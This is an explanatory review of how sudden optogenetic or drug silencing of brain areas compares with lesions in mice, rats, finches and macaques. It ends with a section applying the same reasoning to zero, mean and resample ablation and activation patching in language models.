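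When light was aimed at sensorimotor cortex, the region where a rodent's motor and touch areas overlap, on the side opposite the reaching paw, the mice began the reach in only 35 of 459 trials, compared with 3,675 of 3,692 trials without light. Light on the same region of the other hemisphere, on visual cortex or on frontal cortex made almost no difference. When the light came on during the reach, the paw froze partway, after 72 to 170 milliseconds in one representative mouse. The paw often moved on to the next step of the movement before it froze, so momentum alone doesn't explain the delay.

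The mice kept grooming and chewing while the light was on, and they could still lick up a pellet placed near the mouth, so they were not paralysed. The grooming shows that the light didn't disturb every circuit that moves the front leg, but these controls don't exclude an off-target effect on only the circuits that carry out the trained reach.

When the light went off, the mice reached immediately in 436 of 467 trials, and the paw followed its normal path. Even without a tone or a pellet, they reached in 192 of 224 trials, about a quarter of a second after the light ended. Untrained mice never did this. Cortical neurons fire a burst of spikes when a long inhibition ends, and this burst may set off the reach. Guo and colleagues concluded that cortical activity is both necessary and sufficient for the learned movement, but they allow that another area may store the movement, with the end of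 the inhibition only triggering it.

Guo and colleagues made no lesions. In *Conserved role of primary motor cortex in the control of prehension*, Aparicio, Ghuman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a lesion on a similar task in freely moving mice. They trained four mice for eight weeks, then caused a small stroke that destroyed the primary motor cortex (M1) opposite the preferred paw. Over the following month, the mice retrieved the pellet in 16 per cent of attempts, down from 60 per cent.

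The reach still took about a tenth of a second, and the paw landed as close to the pellet as before. The grasp took more than twice as long, 0.07 seconds instead of 0.03, and the paw opened too wide, 5.3 millimetres instead of 3.8.

Sudden silencing stopped the whole movement from the first lift of the paw, while the lesion impaired only the grasp. If the two tasks are comparable, the reach, but not the grasp, shows the same mismatch between silencing and damage as the rats' lever presses. Motor cortex probably contributes something to the grasp that the mice could not replace within a month. The comparison is rough because Aparicio's four mice had practised for longer and the light Guo used also silenced touch areas.

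After M1 lesions, two macaques at first reached for a touchscreen slowly and indirectly. Reaching had recovered by day 11 in one and day 15 in the other, but on those days both were still slow to grasp and lift an object. Aparicio and colleagues say that all their monkeys eventually regained the grasp through weeks and months of rehabilitation, but don't show the data. These lesions alone can't show whether the early trouble with reaching came from an off-target effect or from a real loss that other areas later compensated for.

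These results also narrow an explanation Guo and colleagues gave for why their findings differed from those of the rat lesion studies. They noted that a rat at the lever has to learn a time interval, whereas their mice had to learn where the pellet was and reach precisely for it, and suggested that animals need cortex for skilled interactions with objects. Aparicio's mice still reached the right place without M1, so an animal that only has to aim at a familiar target may not need M1 for long. M1's role in shaping the paw around the object seems harder to replace.

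### Months of practice

Guo's mice had practised for weeks. Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues (2019), in *Disengagement of motor cortex from movement control during long-term learning*, trained mice on a simpler movement for two months. Each mouse held a joystick in its left forepaw and, after a sound, pressed it into a target zone to get water, 100 times a day. The mice took an average of 23 days to reach their peak speed and consistency.

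The researchers silenced M1 in both hemispheres on about 12 per cent of trials, again by exciting inhibitory neurons with light. On control days they pointed the same light at the metal bar that held the mouse's head.

| Stage | Days of training | Mice | Effect of silencing M1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 4 to 8 | 13 | Mice often did not start, and usually missed the target when they did. They moved late and slowly and sometimes lost their grip. |
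| Middle | 20 to 25 | 10 | Mice still failed more often and moved late and slowly, but most effects were smaller. |
| Late | 61 to 69 | 13 | No measure changed significantly, though one came close (P = 0.06). |

Some mice experienced silencing at more than one stage and might have learned to cope with it, but the effect of silencing also shrank in mice that had never experienced it before.

Silencing M1 made the presses fail on day 4 but not on day 61, so suddenly silencing motor cortex need not disrupt a learned movement. If losing M1's output always upset the circuits that receive it, the presses should have failed on both days. The early failures are harder to interpret because M1's role may have been instructive or merely permissive, and Hwang and colleagues say that their results can't distinguish the two.

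But practice alone can't explain why muscimol disrupted the rats' lever presses. The rats needed at least 10,000 trials to master their task, and the mice had done only about 6,000 by day 60. The experiments also differed in how long the silencing lasted, which was seconds with light and hours with the drug. And a mouse only had to get the joystick into a zone, while a rat had to time its second press to within 140 milliseconds. Neither laboratory tried the other's method on its own task, so we don't know which difference matters.

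Hwang and colleagues also imaged neurons in the upper layers of M1 in five mice. From the early to the middle stage, the pattern of activity became more similar from one press to the next. It then became more variable again, although the presses stayed just as regular. They suggest that M1 first refines its own activity and uses it to train a second pathway, which gradually takes over. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not record from the second pathway.

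A later experiment by Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues (2021), *Disengagement of Motor Cortex during Long-Term Learning Tracks the Performance Level*, tested whether the need for motor cortex depends on the passage of time or on the animal's skill. They trained 22 mice for about 55 days to push a joystick forwards or downwards, depending on which way stripes moved across a screen. Most mice became more consistent in one direction than the other, usually forwards.

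The researchers then silenced M1 in ten of the mice. In the less consistent direction, the share of trials in which the mouse entered the wrong target rose by 16 to 49 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). In the more consistent direction, the change was between −8 and 17 points, which is compatible with no effect. The mice had practised both directions for the same number of weeks, so practice time alone doesn't make a mouse independent of M1.

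This experiment doesn't prove that greater skill makes a movement independent of M1, because the researchers did not choose which direction each mouse would master. A direction that is awkward for the paw might be both harder to perform consistently and more dependent on M1.

Silencing M1 also somewhat impaired movements in both directions. The mice more often moved too soon or failed to reach either target, even in the direction they did best. Yet mice that learned only one direction had shown no significant deficit after a similar number of weeks. Having to choose between two movements on every trial may have kept M1 necessary in the second experiment. These were separate experiments with different rules, so the comparison only suggests this.

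### One sequence or several

Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution depends on demands*, tested the effect of choice directly in rats. Ölveczky's laboratory gave the rats three levers to press in a set order. Six rats practised one sequence until it was fast and smooth. The researchers then destroyed primary and secondary motor cortex on both sides of the brain.

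After the lesions, these rats did worse for a few days, but all but one then returned to their earlier success rate. The speed and path of their paws did not change significantly. The exception had learned to reach the levers in a contorted posture, which may have needed finer control. Mizes and colleagues attribute the brief dip to surgery and recovery. A related study in the same laboratory supports this explanation, since a sham operation or a break in training also caused a brief dip. But the last days of an off-target effect would look much the same.

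Another seven rats learned a flexible version of the task, in which the sequence changed every six trials. In the first three trials, lights showed the rat which lever to press next. In the last three, it had to repeat the sequence from memory. There were 12 possible sequences, so guessing would succeed about 8 per cent of the time. After the lesions, these rats did not do significantly better than chance (P = 0.07 with lights and P = 0.26 from memory), and a month of further training did not restore their performance.

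The rats could still press a single lever without difficulty, and barriers between the levers made it unlikely that a clumsy rat would hit the wrong one. In most errors, they turned towards the wrong lever and pressed it. They had apparently lost the ability to use the lights or their memory to decide which lever to press next. Their movements also became slower and more variable, even when they pressed the right sequence.

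The same seven rats had also practised one fixed sequence, in separate sessions, as often and as successfully as the first group. Before the lesions, their movements in this sequence were just as fast and regular. Afterwards they could not perform it reliably either, even after extended training. So losing motor cortex spared the fixed sequence in rats that had learned nothing else, but not in rats that also had to follow cues.

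To explain this, Mizes and colleagues built a neural network with one module each for motor cortex, the striatum and the brainstem. Only the cortical module received the cues, and it learned from its errors relative to the correct movement. The striatal module learned by reinforcement. After each rewarded trial, it became more likely to follow each movement with the one the whole network had made next in that trial.

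If press A always comes before press B, the striatal module can learn to produce B from A alone. In networks that learned one sequence, the cortical module contributed less and less, and the researchers could eventually remove it with little harm to performance. If A sometimes comes before B and sometimes before C, only the cue determines which comes next, and the striatal module doesn't receive the cue. In networks trained on both fixed and cued sequences, the striatal module therefore never took over the fixed sequence.

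Mizes and colleagues say that this outcome follows directly from the learning rule and from giving the cues only to cortex. The model therefore shows that their explanation is coherent, but not that a rat's brain learns this way. It also makes a prediction they have not tested: if the cue task used different movements, such as nose pokes, a fixed sequence of lever presses should not depend on motor cortex.

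The effect of training on a second task may extend beyond movement. Mizes and colleagues describe experiments in which mice could do a simple navigation task while researchers silenced much of their cortex, but mice that had previously learned a harder navigation task needed several cortical areas to do the simple one.

### The cortical and thalamic inputs to the striatum

The model assumes that the striatum can take over a skill, and experiments on the original lever task support this. Wolff and colleagues permanently silenced the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum, using two viruses and the same toxin that silenced part of HVC in the finches.

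In rats that had not yet learned the task, this silencing prevented learning. Intact rats needed about 19,000 trials to reach the laboratory's standard, but none of these rats reached it within 30,000, and some still had not after 60,000. The same silencing did not impair performance in expert rats. So motor cortex seems to guide learning through the striatum, as in the model.

The researchers silenced thalamic neurons that project to the striatum in another group of expert rats. These rats kept pressing for water but lost their timing and their individual movement patterns. Each rat reverted to a simple, repetitive press, similar to the other rats' presses and to its own in the first days of training. Extended practice did not help. If the cause had been an off-target disturbance that faded over days, the rats could have partly recovered, so the skill probably depends on these thalamic neurons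 permanently.

Further evidence that the striatum stores the skill came from a drug called ZIP, which reverses the strengthening of connections between neurons. ZIP in the striatum erased the skill, and the rats took about 25,000 trials to relearn it. ZIP in motor cortex caused at most a brief drop in performance. Researchers still debate exactly how ZIP works, but the rats could relearn the skill, which suggests that the drug had not destroyed the circuit.

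These results have two limitations. The virus reached only about half of the intended cortical neurons in the treated areas, and the rest may have been enough for a practised rat to perform the task. The toxin also acts permanently, and the rats returned to the task after a five-day break, so the experiment resembles a lesion more than a muscimol injection. It shows that expert rats can do without much of this pathway, but not what would happen in the first minutes after its loss.

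### When the need for cortex changes within a second

In the joystick experiments, mice took weeks to stop depending on motor cortex. *Dynamic engagement of the motor cortex in controlling movement*, a preprint by Dragoi, Loschinskey and colleagues (2026), reports a similar change within a single bout of licking. After a sound, mice licked at a spout that moved between three positions, and received water at the first contact. Silencing the motor areas for the tongue at the start of the bout stopped many licks and disrupted the aim of the rest. Silencing the same areas from the fourth contact onwards had no detectable effect.

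The researchers then retrained the same four mice, adding a second drop of water at the sixth contact on half the trials. Silencing from the fourth contact now slowed the licking, and the mice could no longer direct their tongues to the side. The movement and the first drop were the same as before, and the only difference was that more water might come. The extra training can't easily account for the change, since practice had made the joystick mice less dependent on cortex.

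Dragoi and colleagues propose that motor cortex is necessary while a mouse is unsure whether it will soon have to switch from searching for water to drinking it. Expecting a reward was not enough on its own to keep motor cortex active. When the reward was stimulation of dopamine neurons instead of water, its activity fell after the first lick, even though the reward came only at the fourth contact.

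Their recordings also suggest a simpler reason why late silencing did no harm in the first task. By the fourth contact, activity in motor cortex had already fallen close to its resting level, so the light had little left to silence. When a second drop was possible, activity stayed high, so the light removed a strong input to the circuits that move the tongue, and any off-target effect should be larger. The experiment therefore shows when the mice depend on motor cortex, but not whether they need information from it.

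The small amount of activity that remained late in the first task still predicted the tongue's movements, yet silencing it changed nothing. Aparicio and colleagues also found that, in four intact mice, neurons in the deep layers of M1 that project to the red nucleus, a movement centre in the midbrain, responded steadily during the pellet task over three months of training. They take this as evidence that M1 stays engaged, but because activity can predict a movement without being needed for it, their lesions are better evidence.

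The light pulses in Otchy's rats had suggested that motor cortex can disrupt a movement that doesn't depend on it. *Corticothalamic neurons in motor cortex have a permissive role in motor execution* (2025) examined M1 neurons that project to the thalamus and mostly fall quiet while a mouse moves. Exciting them with light hindered a trained forelimb movement, more strongly as training went on, but had little effect on walking or running. These neurons are permissive in a different sense from Nif or motor cortex as a whole, because they permit the movement by being quiet rather than active.

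Practice made silencing M1 less harmful in the joystick task but made the wrong kind of M1 activity more harmful in this one. The findings are compatible if a practised movement runs mainly through other circuits that M1 can still affect.

### Which movements survive a lesion

Four features make an animal more likely to keep a learned movement after losing motor cortex, but the evidence for each has a different weakness.

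| Feature | Most direct evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The movement needs no fine control of the paw or fingers | Mice and macaques with M1 lesions kept or regained the reach while the grasp stayed impaired | Only four mice and five macaques |
| Each step follows predictably from the one before | Lesioned rats kept a fixed sequence but lost sequences set by lights or memory | The rats that kept the fixed sequence had learned nothing else |
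| No other task uses the same movements in a different order | The same lesion abolished a fixed sequence only in rats that also followed cues | Small, separate groups of six and seven rats |
| The animal has practised until it moves consistently | The same silencing of M1 impaired joystick presses early in training but not after 60 days | Sudden silencing, with no matching lesions |

Of these, length of training is the least certain predictor of a lesion's effect. Aparicio's mice practised for eight weeks and still lost the grasp, so practice doesn't compensate for a need for dexterity. Mizes's seven rats had practised the fixed sequence as much as the other six and still lost it, so practice doesn't compensate for the effects of a cue task either. Practice seems to make a movement independent of motor cortex only when other circuits can learn to produce it.

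The original lever task has all four features, so we should expect a rat to keep the skill after a lesion. The rat's failure under muscimol may therefore still well be an off-target effect. If sudden silencing disrupts a grasp or a cued sequence, it is more likely that motor cortex really contributes to the movement, because lesions also leave a lasting deficit.

These predictions come mostly from rodents. Hwang and colleagues warn that M1 lesions tend to cause severe, long-lasting deficits in primates, especially humans. The macaques' recovery of reaching suggests that some of the same rules apply to primates, but Aparicio and colleagues note that primates have much finer control of individual fingers. People also use the same hand movements in many different orders every day, and Mizes's rats continued to need motor cortex under that condition.

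## How can an experimenter tell missing information from a downstream disturbance?

It took years of work on motor cortex before researchers could make a reasonable guess about which learned movements need it. For a less closely studied area, an experimenter needs to know what counts as a contribution to a behaviour and which experiments could reveal one.

### Permissive and instructive areas

Otchy and colleagues call an area instructive if it contributes information or computation that a behaviour needs and that the system producing the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. They call an area permissive if suddenly silencing it makes the behaviour fail, even though it supplies no essential information. They borrowed the distinction from research on genetic and molecular networks, where it is also hard to assign a function to one part of a connected system.

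A permissive area is still a cause of the behaviour, and suddenly silencing Nif does disrupt the finch's song. But blocking the blood supply to HVC would presumably stop the song too, even though the artery doesn't store it, so the disruption alone doesn't show that Nif stores the song.

The same area can be permissive for one behaviour and instructive for another. Otchy and colleagues suspect that Nif and motor cortex can disturb the circuits for song and lever presses because both areas instruct those circuits at other times. Nif gives HVC auditory signals that a young bird needs to copy its tutor, and motor cortex is needed while a rat is learning its lever sequence. An area's classification also depends on how long after silencing the behaviour is tested. An adult finch's song needs Nif in the first hours after it falls silent, but not two days later.

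These definitions don't cover an area that normally supplies the information for a behaviour when another area could supply it too. Such an area isn't permissive, because it provides information, and it isn't strictly instructive, because the information is available elsewhere. Quintana and colleagues use "instructive" more loosely to include such an area, and call it the default if the brain normally relies on it. Much of the disagreement about lesions and sudden silencing concerns default areas, because a lesion can make them look unnecessary.

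### Four possible results

An experimenter who tests the same behaviour during sudden silencing and again days or weeks after a lesion can get four combinations of results.

| During sudden silencing | Long after a lesion | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deficit | Deficit | The area supplies something that the rest of the brain can't replace in that time | The lesion also harmed other tissue, or a downstream circuit never adjusted to losing a steady input |
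| Deficit | No deficit | The behaviour can do without the area, which was either permissive or a default | These two results alone can't tell which |
| No deficit | No deficit | The behaviour doesn't need the area under these conditions | The silencing was too weak, or another area covered for it at once |
| No deficit | Deficit | The lesion did more than remove the area's activity during the task | The silencing was too weak, or the brain needs the area between tests to maintain the skill |

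A lasting deficit therefore doesn't prove that an area is instructive. Homeostatic regulation can adjust a neuron only so far, and a downstream circuit might need steady input that no other source can provide. Losing an area that supplied only this input would cause a permanent deficit, even though the area carried no information.

It's also risky to conclude much from silencing that has no effect. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, researchers used light to suppress a small part of MT, a visual area that responds to motion. This biased the monkeys' judgements of direction, but the effect disappeared on two different time scales. Averaging over a long enough period could have hidden it, and the paper includes a caution about inactivation experiments that fail to affect behaviour.

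The last combination in the table is uncommon. Otchy and colleagues note that sudden effects are almost always more severe. But the same cause can account for part of a lesion's effect. When Quintana and colleagues removed the primary visual cortex (V1) of seven trained mice, the mice needed a stronger contrast to detect a striped pattern. They improved over the following week but were still worse on days 7 to 10 than before the operation. Other mice that lost a touch area instead had much less trouble on the first day, so the surgery itself wasn't the main cause. The remaining deficit could reflect the loss of something that only V1 provides, or the secondary loss of neurons in the thalamus.

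### Measuring what the light silences

Before attributing a behavioural deficit to a downstream circuit, an experimenter has to know how much tissue the manipulation silenced. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared eight optogenetic methods in awake mice, some that excite inhibitory neurons and some that suppress excitatory neurons directly, and recorded how cells responded at different distances from the light.

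Blue light fell to half its strength about 0.14 millimetres to the side of the beam and 0.3 millimetres down, but with most methods the silencing spread about a millimetre. In a brain about 10 millimetres long, that can easily include a neighbouring area.

Orange light illuminated 28 times as much tissue as blue light, but it silenced neurons over about the same distance. Li and colleagues explain this by the strong connections between cortical neurons. When a patch of cortex goes quiet, the neurons around it lose some of their usual input and fire less too. Their measurements support this explanation, because both excitatory and inhibitory neurons around the patch fired less. If the light had directly excited the inhibitory neurons there, they should have fired more.

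Much of what looks like spread is an off-target effect inside the cortex. Detecting it requires recording from the surrounding neurons, because injecting a dye or mapping the light would not reveal it. Li and colleagues reduced its reach to about half a millimetre by confining the light-sensitive protein with a small virus injection, but they couldn't eliminate the effect.

Neurons began to fire less about 4 milliseconds after the light came on and reached their lowest rate at about 18 milliseconds. Silencing also has after-effects. When the light went off, the neurons fired above their normal rate for several hundred milliseconds. This rebound was about 10 per cent above normal after half a second of light and more than 30 per cent after four seconds, even at low power.

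An experimenter who silences an area early in a task could therefore mistake the effect of the rebound for that of the silencing. Guo's mice may have been responding to a rebound when the light went off and they reached for a pellet that wasn't there. Li and colleagues found that dimming the light gradually over about a tenth of a second, or using shorter pulses, reduces the problem.

### Recording from the downstream circuit

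The off-target explanation concerns activity in another circuit, so the most direct test is to record there. A change in the downstream circuit's activity is not enough to confirm the explanation, because the activity would also change if the silenced area had been sending it information.

An experimenter can record from the downstream area and see whether its old pattern of activity returns while the lesioned area is still missing. Homeostatic regulation can't recreate a pattern that depended on information from outside, so a return suggests that the lesion only disturbed the downstream area. After an electrical lesion of Nif in finches, HVC's pattern during song returned within days, which is good evidence for an off-target effect. Another input to HVC could have replaced Nif, though, so the recordings aren't conclusive.

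It is hard to predict what the recording will show. Li and colleagues point out that suddenly silencing the thalamus makes cortical activity collapse, while silencing a frontal motor area on one side of the brain hardly affects the same area on the other side, although many axons connect the two. A map of anatomical connections would suggest a disturbance in both cases.

The disturbance may even be an increase in firing rather than the expected decrease. In *Optogenetics reveals paradoxical network stabilizations in hippocampal CA1 and CA3*, Watkins de Jong, Mohagheghi Nejad and colleagues (2023) used light to suppress neurons in the rat hippocampus while recording from cells at several distances from the light. In CA3, a region that sends signals to CA1, many cells near the light went quiet. But 0.6 millimetres away, 19 of 35 excitatory neurons and 20 of 63 inhibitory neurons fired significantly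 more. Silencing CA3 also made some inhibitory neurons in CA1 fire more.

Watkins de Jong and colleagues attribute this to networks in which excitatory neurons strongly excite one another and inhibition keeps them from running out of control. Quietening some excitatory cells also quietens the inhibitory cells they drive, which can release other cells from inhibition. A computer model of such networks behaved the same way. The rats were anaesthetised or resting and had no task to do, so the experiment doesn't show how these changes would affect behaviour. But it makes it unsafe to assume that silencing an area simply gives every downstream circuit a little less excitation. According to Watkins de Jong and colleagues, researchers who use optogenetics often don't record neural activity at all, or record it only at the place they illuminate.

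It can also be hard to know where to record, as the rat experiments showed. Brain scans can help because they cover the whole brain at once. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* notes that researchers can scan a monkey within minutes of a drug taking effect, before long-term reorganisation can occur. These scans track blood flow rather than firing. A stroke can change how the two are related, but temporary silencing is not expected to do so straight away. Scans are too slow and coarse to show whether a circuit has lost a pattern like HVC's, so they are better for finding a disturbed area than for explaining the disturbance.

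### Testing soon after a lesion

The off-target explanation predicts that a behaviour will collapse just after a lesion and then recover without practice. To test this, an experimenter has to make the lesion without an operation that keeps the animal from performing. Bray and colleagues made fourteen lesions in two awake monkeys with their device, which passes a current through a grid of recording electrodes. In an anaesthetised pig, a minute of the same current damaged a cone of cortex 3.5 millimetres wide at the surface and about 2 millimetres deep. The same grid records before and after the lesion, so the experimenter can follow activity at the same site.

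The grid records from neurons around the lesion, which is useful for studying how the damaged area reorganises. An experimenter looking for an off-target effect would also need electrodes in the area that used to receive the lost signals, as Otchy and colleagues had in their finches.

Testing an animal an hour after the lesion also gives it practice at the task, so a later recovery could be relearning. To address this, the experimenter can test half of the animals immediately, to see whether the behaviour collapses, and keep the others away from the task until the first group has recovered. If the rested animals then perform normally on their first attempt, they can't have relearned the task. The rested group may fail this test even when the recovery doesn't look like relearning, as with Hong's mice, which were still impaired after three days of rest.

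After its lesion, the rat Kansas in effect rested for ten days, then performed its lever sequence. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015) reports that Ölveczky accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex while injecting muscimol, then decided to destroy that part of it with a toxin to see whether a lesion would have the same effect as the drug. The article's explanation of the result, that the brain can't simply switch to another circuit without practice, is too strong as a general rule. Goshen's mice recalled an old fear memory after CA1 had been silenced for half an hour, apparently by using other structures, and they had no chance to practise. Preventing practice rules out relearning but not a switch to a circuit that could already produce the behaviour.

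### Silencing for longer, then briefly again

Quintana and colleagues designed a three-stage experiment to detect such a switch. The experimenter first silences an area briefly on some trials, then silences it continuously through whole sessions to imitate a lesion, and finally goes back to brief silencing. If the area was only permissive and the downstream circuit has learned to do without its input, brief silencing in the last stage should no longer impair the behaviour. If the deficit returns, the animal is probably using the area's information again.

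Experimenters tested this on V1 in 13 mice. Each mouse held its head still and licked a spout when it saw a patch of moving stripes of varying contrast. They measured the detection threshold, the contrast at which the mouse's rate of correct licks was halfway between its lowest and highest levels. A quarter of trials had no stripes, to catch mice that licked regardless. Blue light silenced the excitatory neurons in V1.

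For six days the light came on in a third of trials, and in those trials the mice needed much more contrast to see the stripes. For the next six days, apart from a transition day with half of each schedule, the light stayed on from before the session until its end, 57 minutes on average. The mice's thresholds recovered, although recordings in other mice showed that continuous light reduced V1's firing by about 76 per cent. After a second transition day, the light again came on in a third of trials. The deficit reappeared at once, and by the fourth day it was as large as at the end of the first stage (P = 0.44 for the difference).

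Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default source of information for this task. When V1 is silent for long enough, the circuits that decide whether to lick start using another source, then go back to V1 when it becomes active again. If the mice had permanently relearned the task with another circuit, brief silencing should not have impaired their performance in the last stage.

During continuous silencing, the mice scored about the same in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one (P = 0.82). Quintana and colleagues reasoned that the mice would have started each session badly if a downstream circuit had adjusted to V1's absence during each session and lost that adjustment overnight, since V1 was active between sessions.

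This check would miss a fast adjustment, however. A fifth of an average session is about 11 minutes, so a circuit that settled within a minute or two would hardly affect the score. Fast adjustment would also explain why the mice coped with constant silencing but not with silencing that came and went every few trials. The main evidence against it is that the mice did not clearly improve during their first half-session of continuous light, so their circuits would have had to learn to settle faster. I think the default explanation is more likely, but recordings from the superior colliculus or another candidate downstream area would make it much stronger.

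The published statistics are also inconsistent about how quickly the mice recovered. According to the main text, the threshold on the first full day of continuous silencing was better than on silenced trials the day before the switch (P < 0.05) and not reliably different from normal (P = 0.12). The figure legend gives P = 0.12 for the first comparison and P < 0.01 for the second, which would mean the mice had not yet recovered. These values match those in the text for the transition day, so they may be a copying mistake. The conclusion about V1 depends less on the exact day of recovery, because by the sixth day the mice saw better under continuous silencing than when brief silencing resumed (P < 0.05).

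Prolonged silencing does not always have the same effect as a lesion. Quintana and colleagues cite an experiment on mice that had learned to tell pure tones apart. The mice recovered within hours of losing auditory cortex, but did not recover when researchers silenced the same area with light for a similar time. Perhaps lesions trigger compensation that silencing doesn't. Or perhaps the cells that the light failed to silence kept sending misleading signals, which a lesion would have removed.

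### Replacing the lost input with a steady one

Quintana and colleagues describe a permissive area as one that may set another area's sensitivity by providing a steady background signal. This suggests a more direct test, in which an experimenter silences the area and gives the downstream circuit an artificial input with about the same average strength as the lost signal but no information about the behaviour. If the behaviour returned, the silenced area's information could not have been necessary.

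In the finches, this would mean silencing Nif with muscimol while a weak, constant light excited HVC. The light would be the same whichever syllable came next, so it couldn't give HVC information about what to sing. In Otchy and colleagues' model, a constant current into each neuron could replace the average input from Nif, and the chain should run nearly normally, but only because the model is built on the assumption that Nif is permissive. Otchy and colleagues did not try this in birds, and Quintana and colleagues did not try it in mice.

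A failure would be much harder to interpret than a success. If the behaviour did not return, the area might have supplied information, or the artificial input might have been too weak, reached the wrong cells, or been too regular. Adding excitation can also make some neurons fire less, as the recordings in the hippocampus show. The experimenter would have to try several strengths and record from the downstream circuit to check that its background activity had returned to normal. A varying input might work better than a constant one. For example, the experimenter could replay the silenced area's own activity from an unrelated moment, which would vary realistically but have the wrong timing for the behaviour.

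### The case for sudden silencing

None of these tests is simple, and relying on lesions alone may seem safer. Bray and colleagues think lesions can give stronger causal evidence than silencing.

Quintana and colleagues instead defend sudden silencing, which is precisely timed and avoids the slow degeneration of connected areas. Their V1 results are a stronger argument for it. The lesioned mice regained most of their ability to detect contrast, so an experimenter who tested them only after a week or more might have decided that V1 contributes little. Yet mice with a working V1 seem to rely on it heavily. A lesion shows what the rest of the brain can do without an area, but a healthy animal can rely heavily on an area that others could replace.

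Ölveczky said in the Nature news story about Kansas, reprinted in Scientific American, that a method such as optogenetics can show that a circuit is able to perform a function, but not necessarily that it normally does. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics at Stanford University, was not surprised that sudden and permanent manipulations have different effects, because the brain operates on several time scales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

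Wolff and Ölveczky, who both worked on the 2015 study, took a similar position in a 2018 review. It examines the assumptions researchers commonly make when they manipulate circuits in behaving animals, and the strengths and limits of each approach. They expect manipulations to help explain what different neurons and circuits contribute, but see difficulty when a large network shares a function. On that view, sudden silencing is a good way to find candidate areas, but researchers should do a second kind of experiment before calling an area "instructive".

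Richard Mooney, who studies songbirds at Duke University, was most concerned about researchers who use temporary methods to map new circuits. Earlier lesion studies had already shown that adult song survives without Nif, so when song collapsed under muscimol, the result immediately looked suspicious. Researchers studying an unexplored circuit would have no earlier lesion result to contradict their first experiment.

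## What does this imply for switching off parts of an artificial neural network?

Researchers who study artificial neural networks often reason as neuroscientists do. They switch off one part of a network, find that it can no longer do a task, and conclude that the part helps to do it. But other parts of the network receive input from the part they switched off, so an off-target effect can mislead these researchers too. They must also decide what to put in place of the missing activity, a choice that an experimenter with muscimol doesn't have.

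Most recent work concerns language models, which predict the next word of a text. Nearly all are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a large block of simple units. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers take as input. Changing one component can therefore affect everything after it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each unit responds to its inputs, and the weights stay fixed once training ends.

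### Ablation and activation patching

To ablate a component, a researcher runs the network on an input and replaces the component's output before later layers receive it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, which contains nothing specific to the current input. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input, often one picked at random.

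Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run into another. Resample ablation is one use of it, but researchers often patch between two inputs that differ in one respect. For example, a language model should continue "The key near the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys near the cabinet" with "are". If copying one head's activity from the second run into the first moves the model towards "are", the head probably carries information about whether the subject is plural. Researchers usually measure the shift with the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two words.

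Patching came to the study of language models from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among its possible causal paths. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, points out that researchers use both patching and ablation to support the informal claim that a component carries a behaviour, although the two measure different things.

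### A toy network with two components

Suppose a network has only two components. Component A always outputs 2. Component B adds an input x to A's output and subtracts 2, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Many real networks contain units with a minimum output like this. At x = 0.6, the intact network outputs 2 + 0.6 − 2 = 0.6.

A's output is the same for every input, so it gives B no information, and B's offset of −2 cancels it. But zero ablation of A lowers the sum inside B to −1.4, so B outputs 0, as it now does for every x up to 2. Someone who saw only this result might well conclude that A computes the answer.

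Mean ablation has no effect, since A's average output is also 2. If we instead leave A's output at zero and change B's offset from −2 to 0, B outputs 0.6 again and matches the intact network at every other x. Similarly, a threshold shift in Otchy and colleagues' model of HVC made up for the loss of Nif's steady input.

Now suppose A signals whether the subject of a sentence is plural or singular, outputting 2.3 for plural and 1.7 for singular. Its average output is still 2 if the two are equally common. If x is 0.6 in both cases, the intact network outputs 0.9 for plural subjects and 0.3 for singular ones.

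| What we do to A | A always outputs 2 | Plural subject (A = 2.3) | Singular subject (A = 1.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Resample ablation, with a value from the other kind of sentence | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Zero ablation, with B's offset changed to 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Neither the mean, the new offset nor any other fixed offset recovers the difference between plural and singular, because B would need 0.3 for plural subjects and −0.3 for singular ones, and it gets that distinction only from A. Zero ablation gives the same result whether or not A carries a signal. Resample ablation separates the two cases most clearly, since it has no effect when A is constant and reverses the answer when A carries the signal. With donors picked at random, though, half would supply the right value, and the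 average damage would look smaller.

### How much the replacement value matters in real models

If the toy network is a good guide, zero and mean ablation should agree only when a component's average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports this pattern. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of units most closely tied to each of many grammatical rules, ablated them, and tested the models on 500 new pairs of sentences per rule. In five models (Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral), the damage from the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The average activity of units in these models was about a ten-thousandth or less. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose units often have averages well away from zero.

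In the same experiment, mean ablation of the units the researchers had selected lowered performance by 7.88 per cent on average, while mean ablation of random units, used as a control, lowered it by 5.82 per cent. Most of the damage was therefore not specific to the selected units.

Mean ablation isn't simply the better method, however. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over prompts and the current prompt's deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Mean ablation of either of two groups of heads, one linked to reasoning and one from the original model before further training, lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The paper treats a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model cannot tolerate the heads' complete removal.

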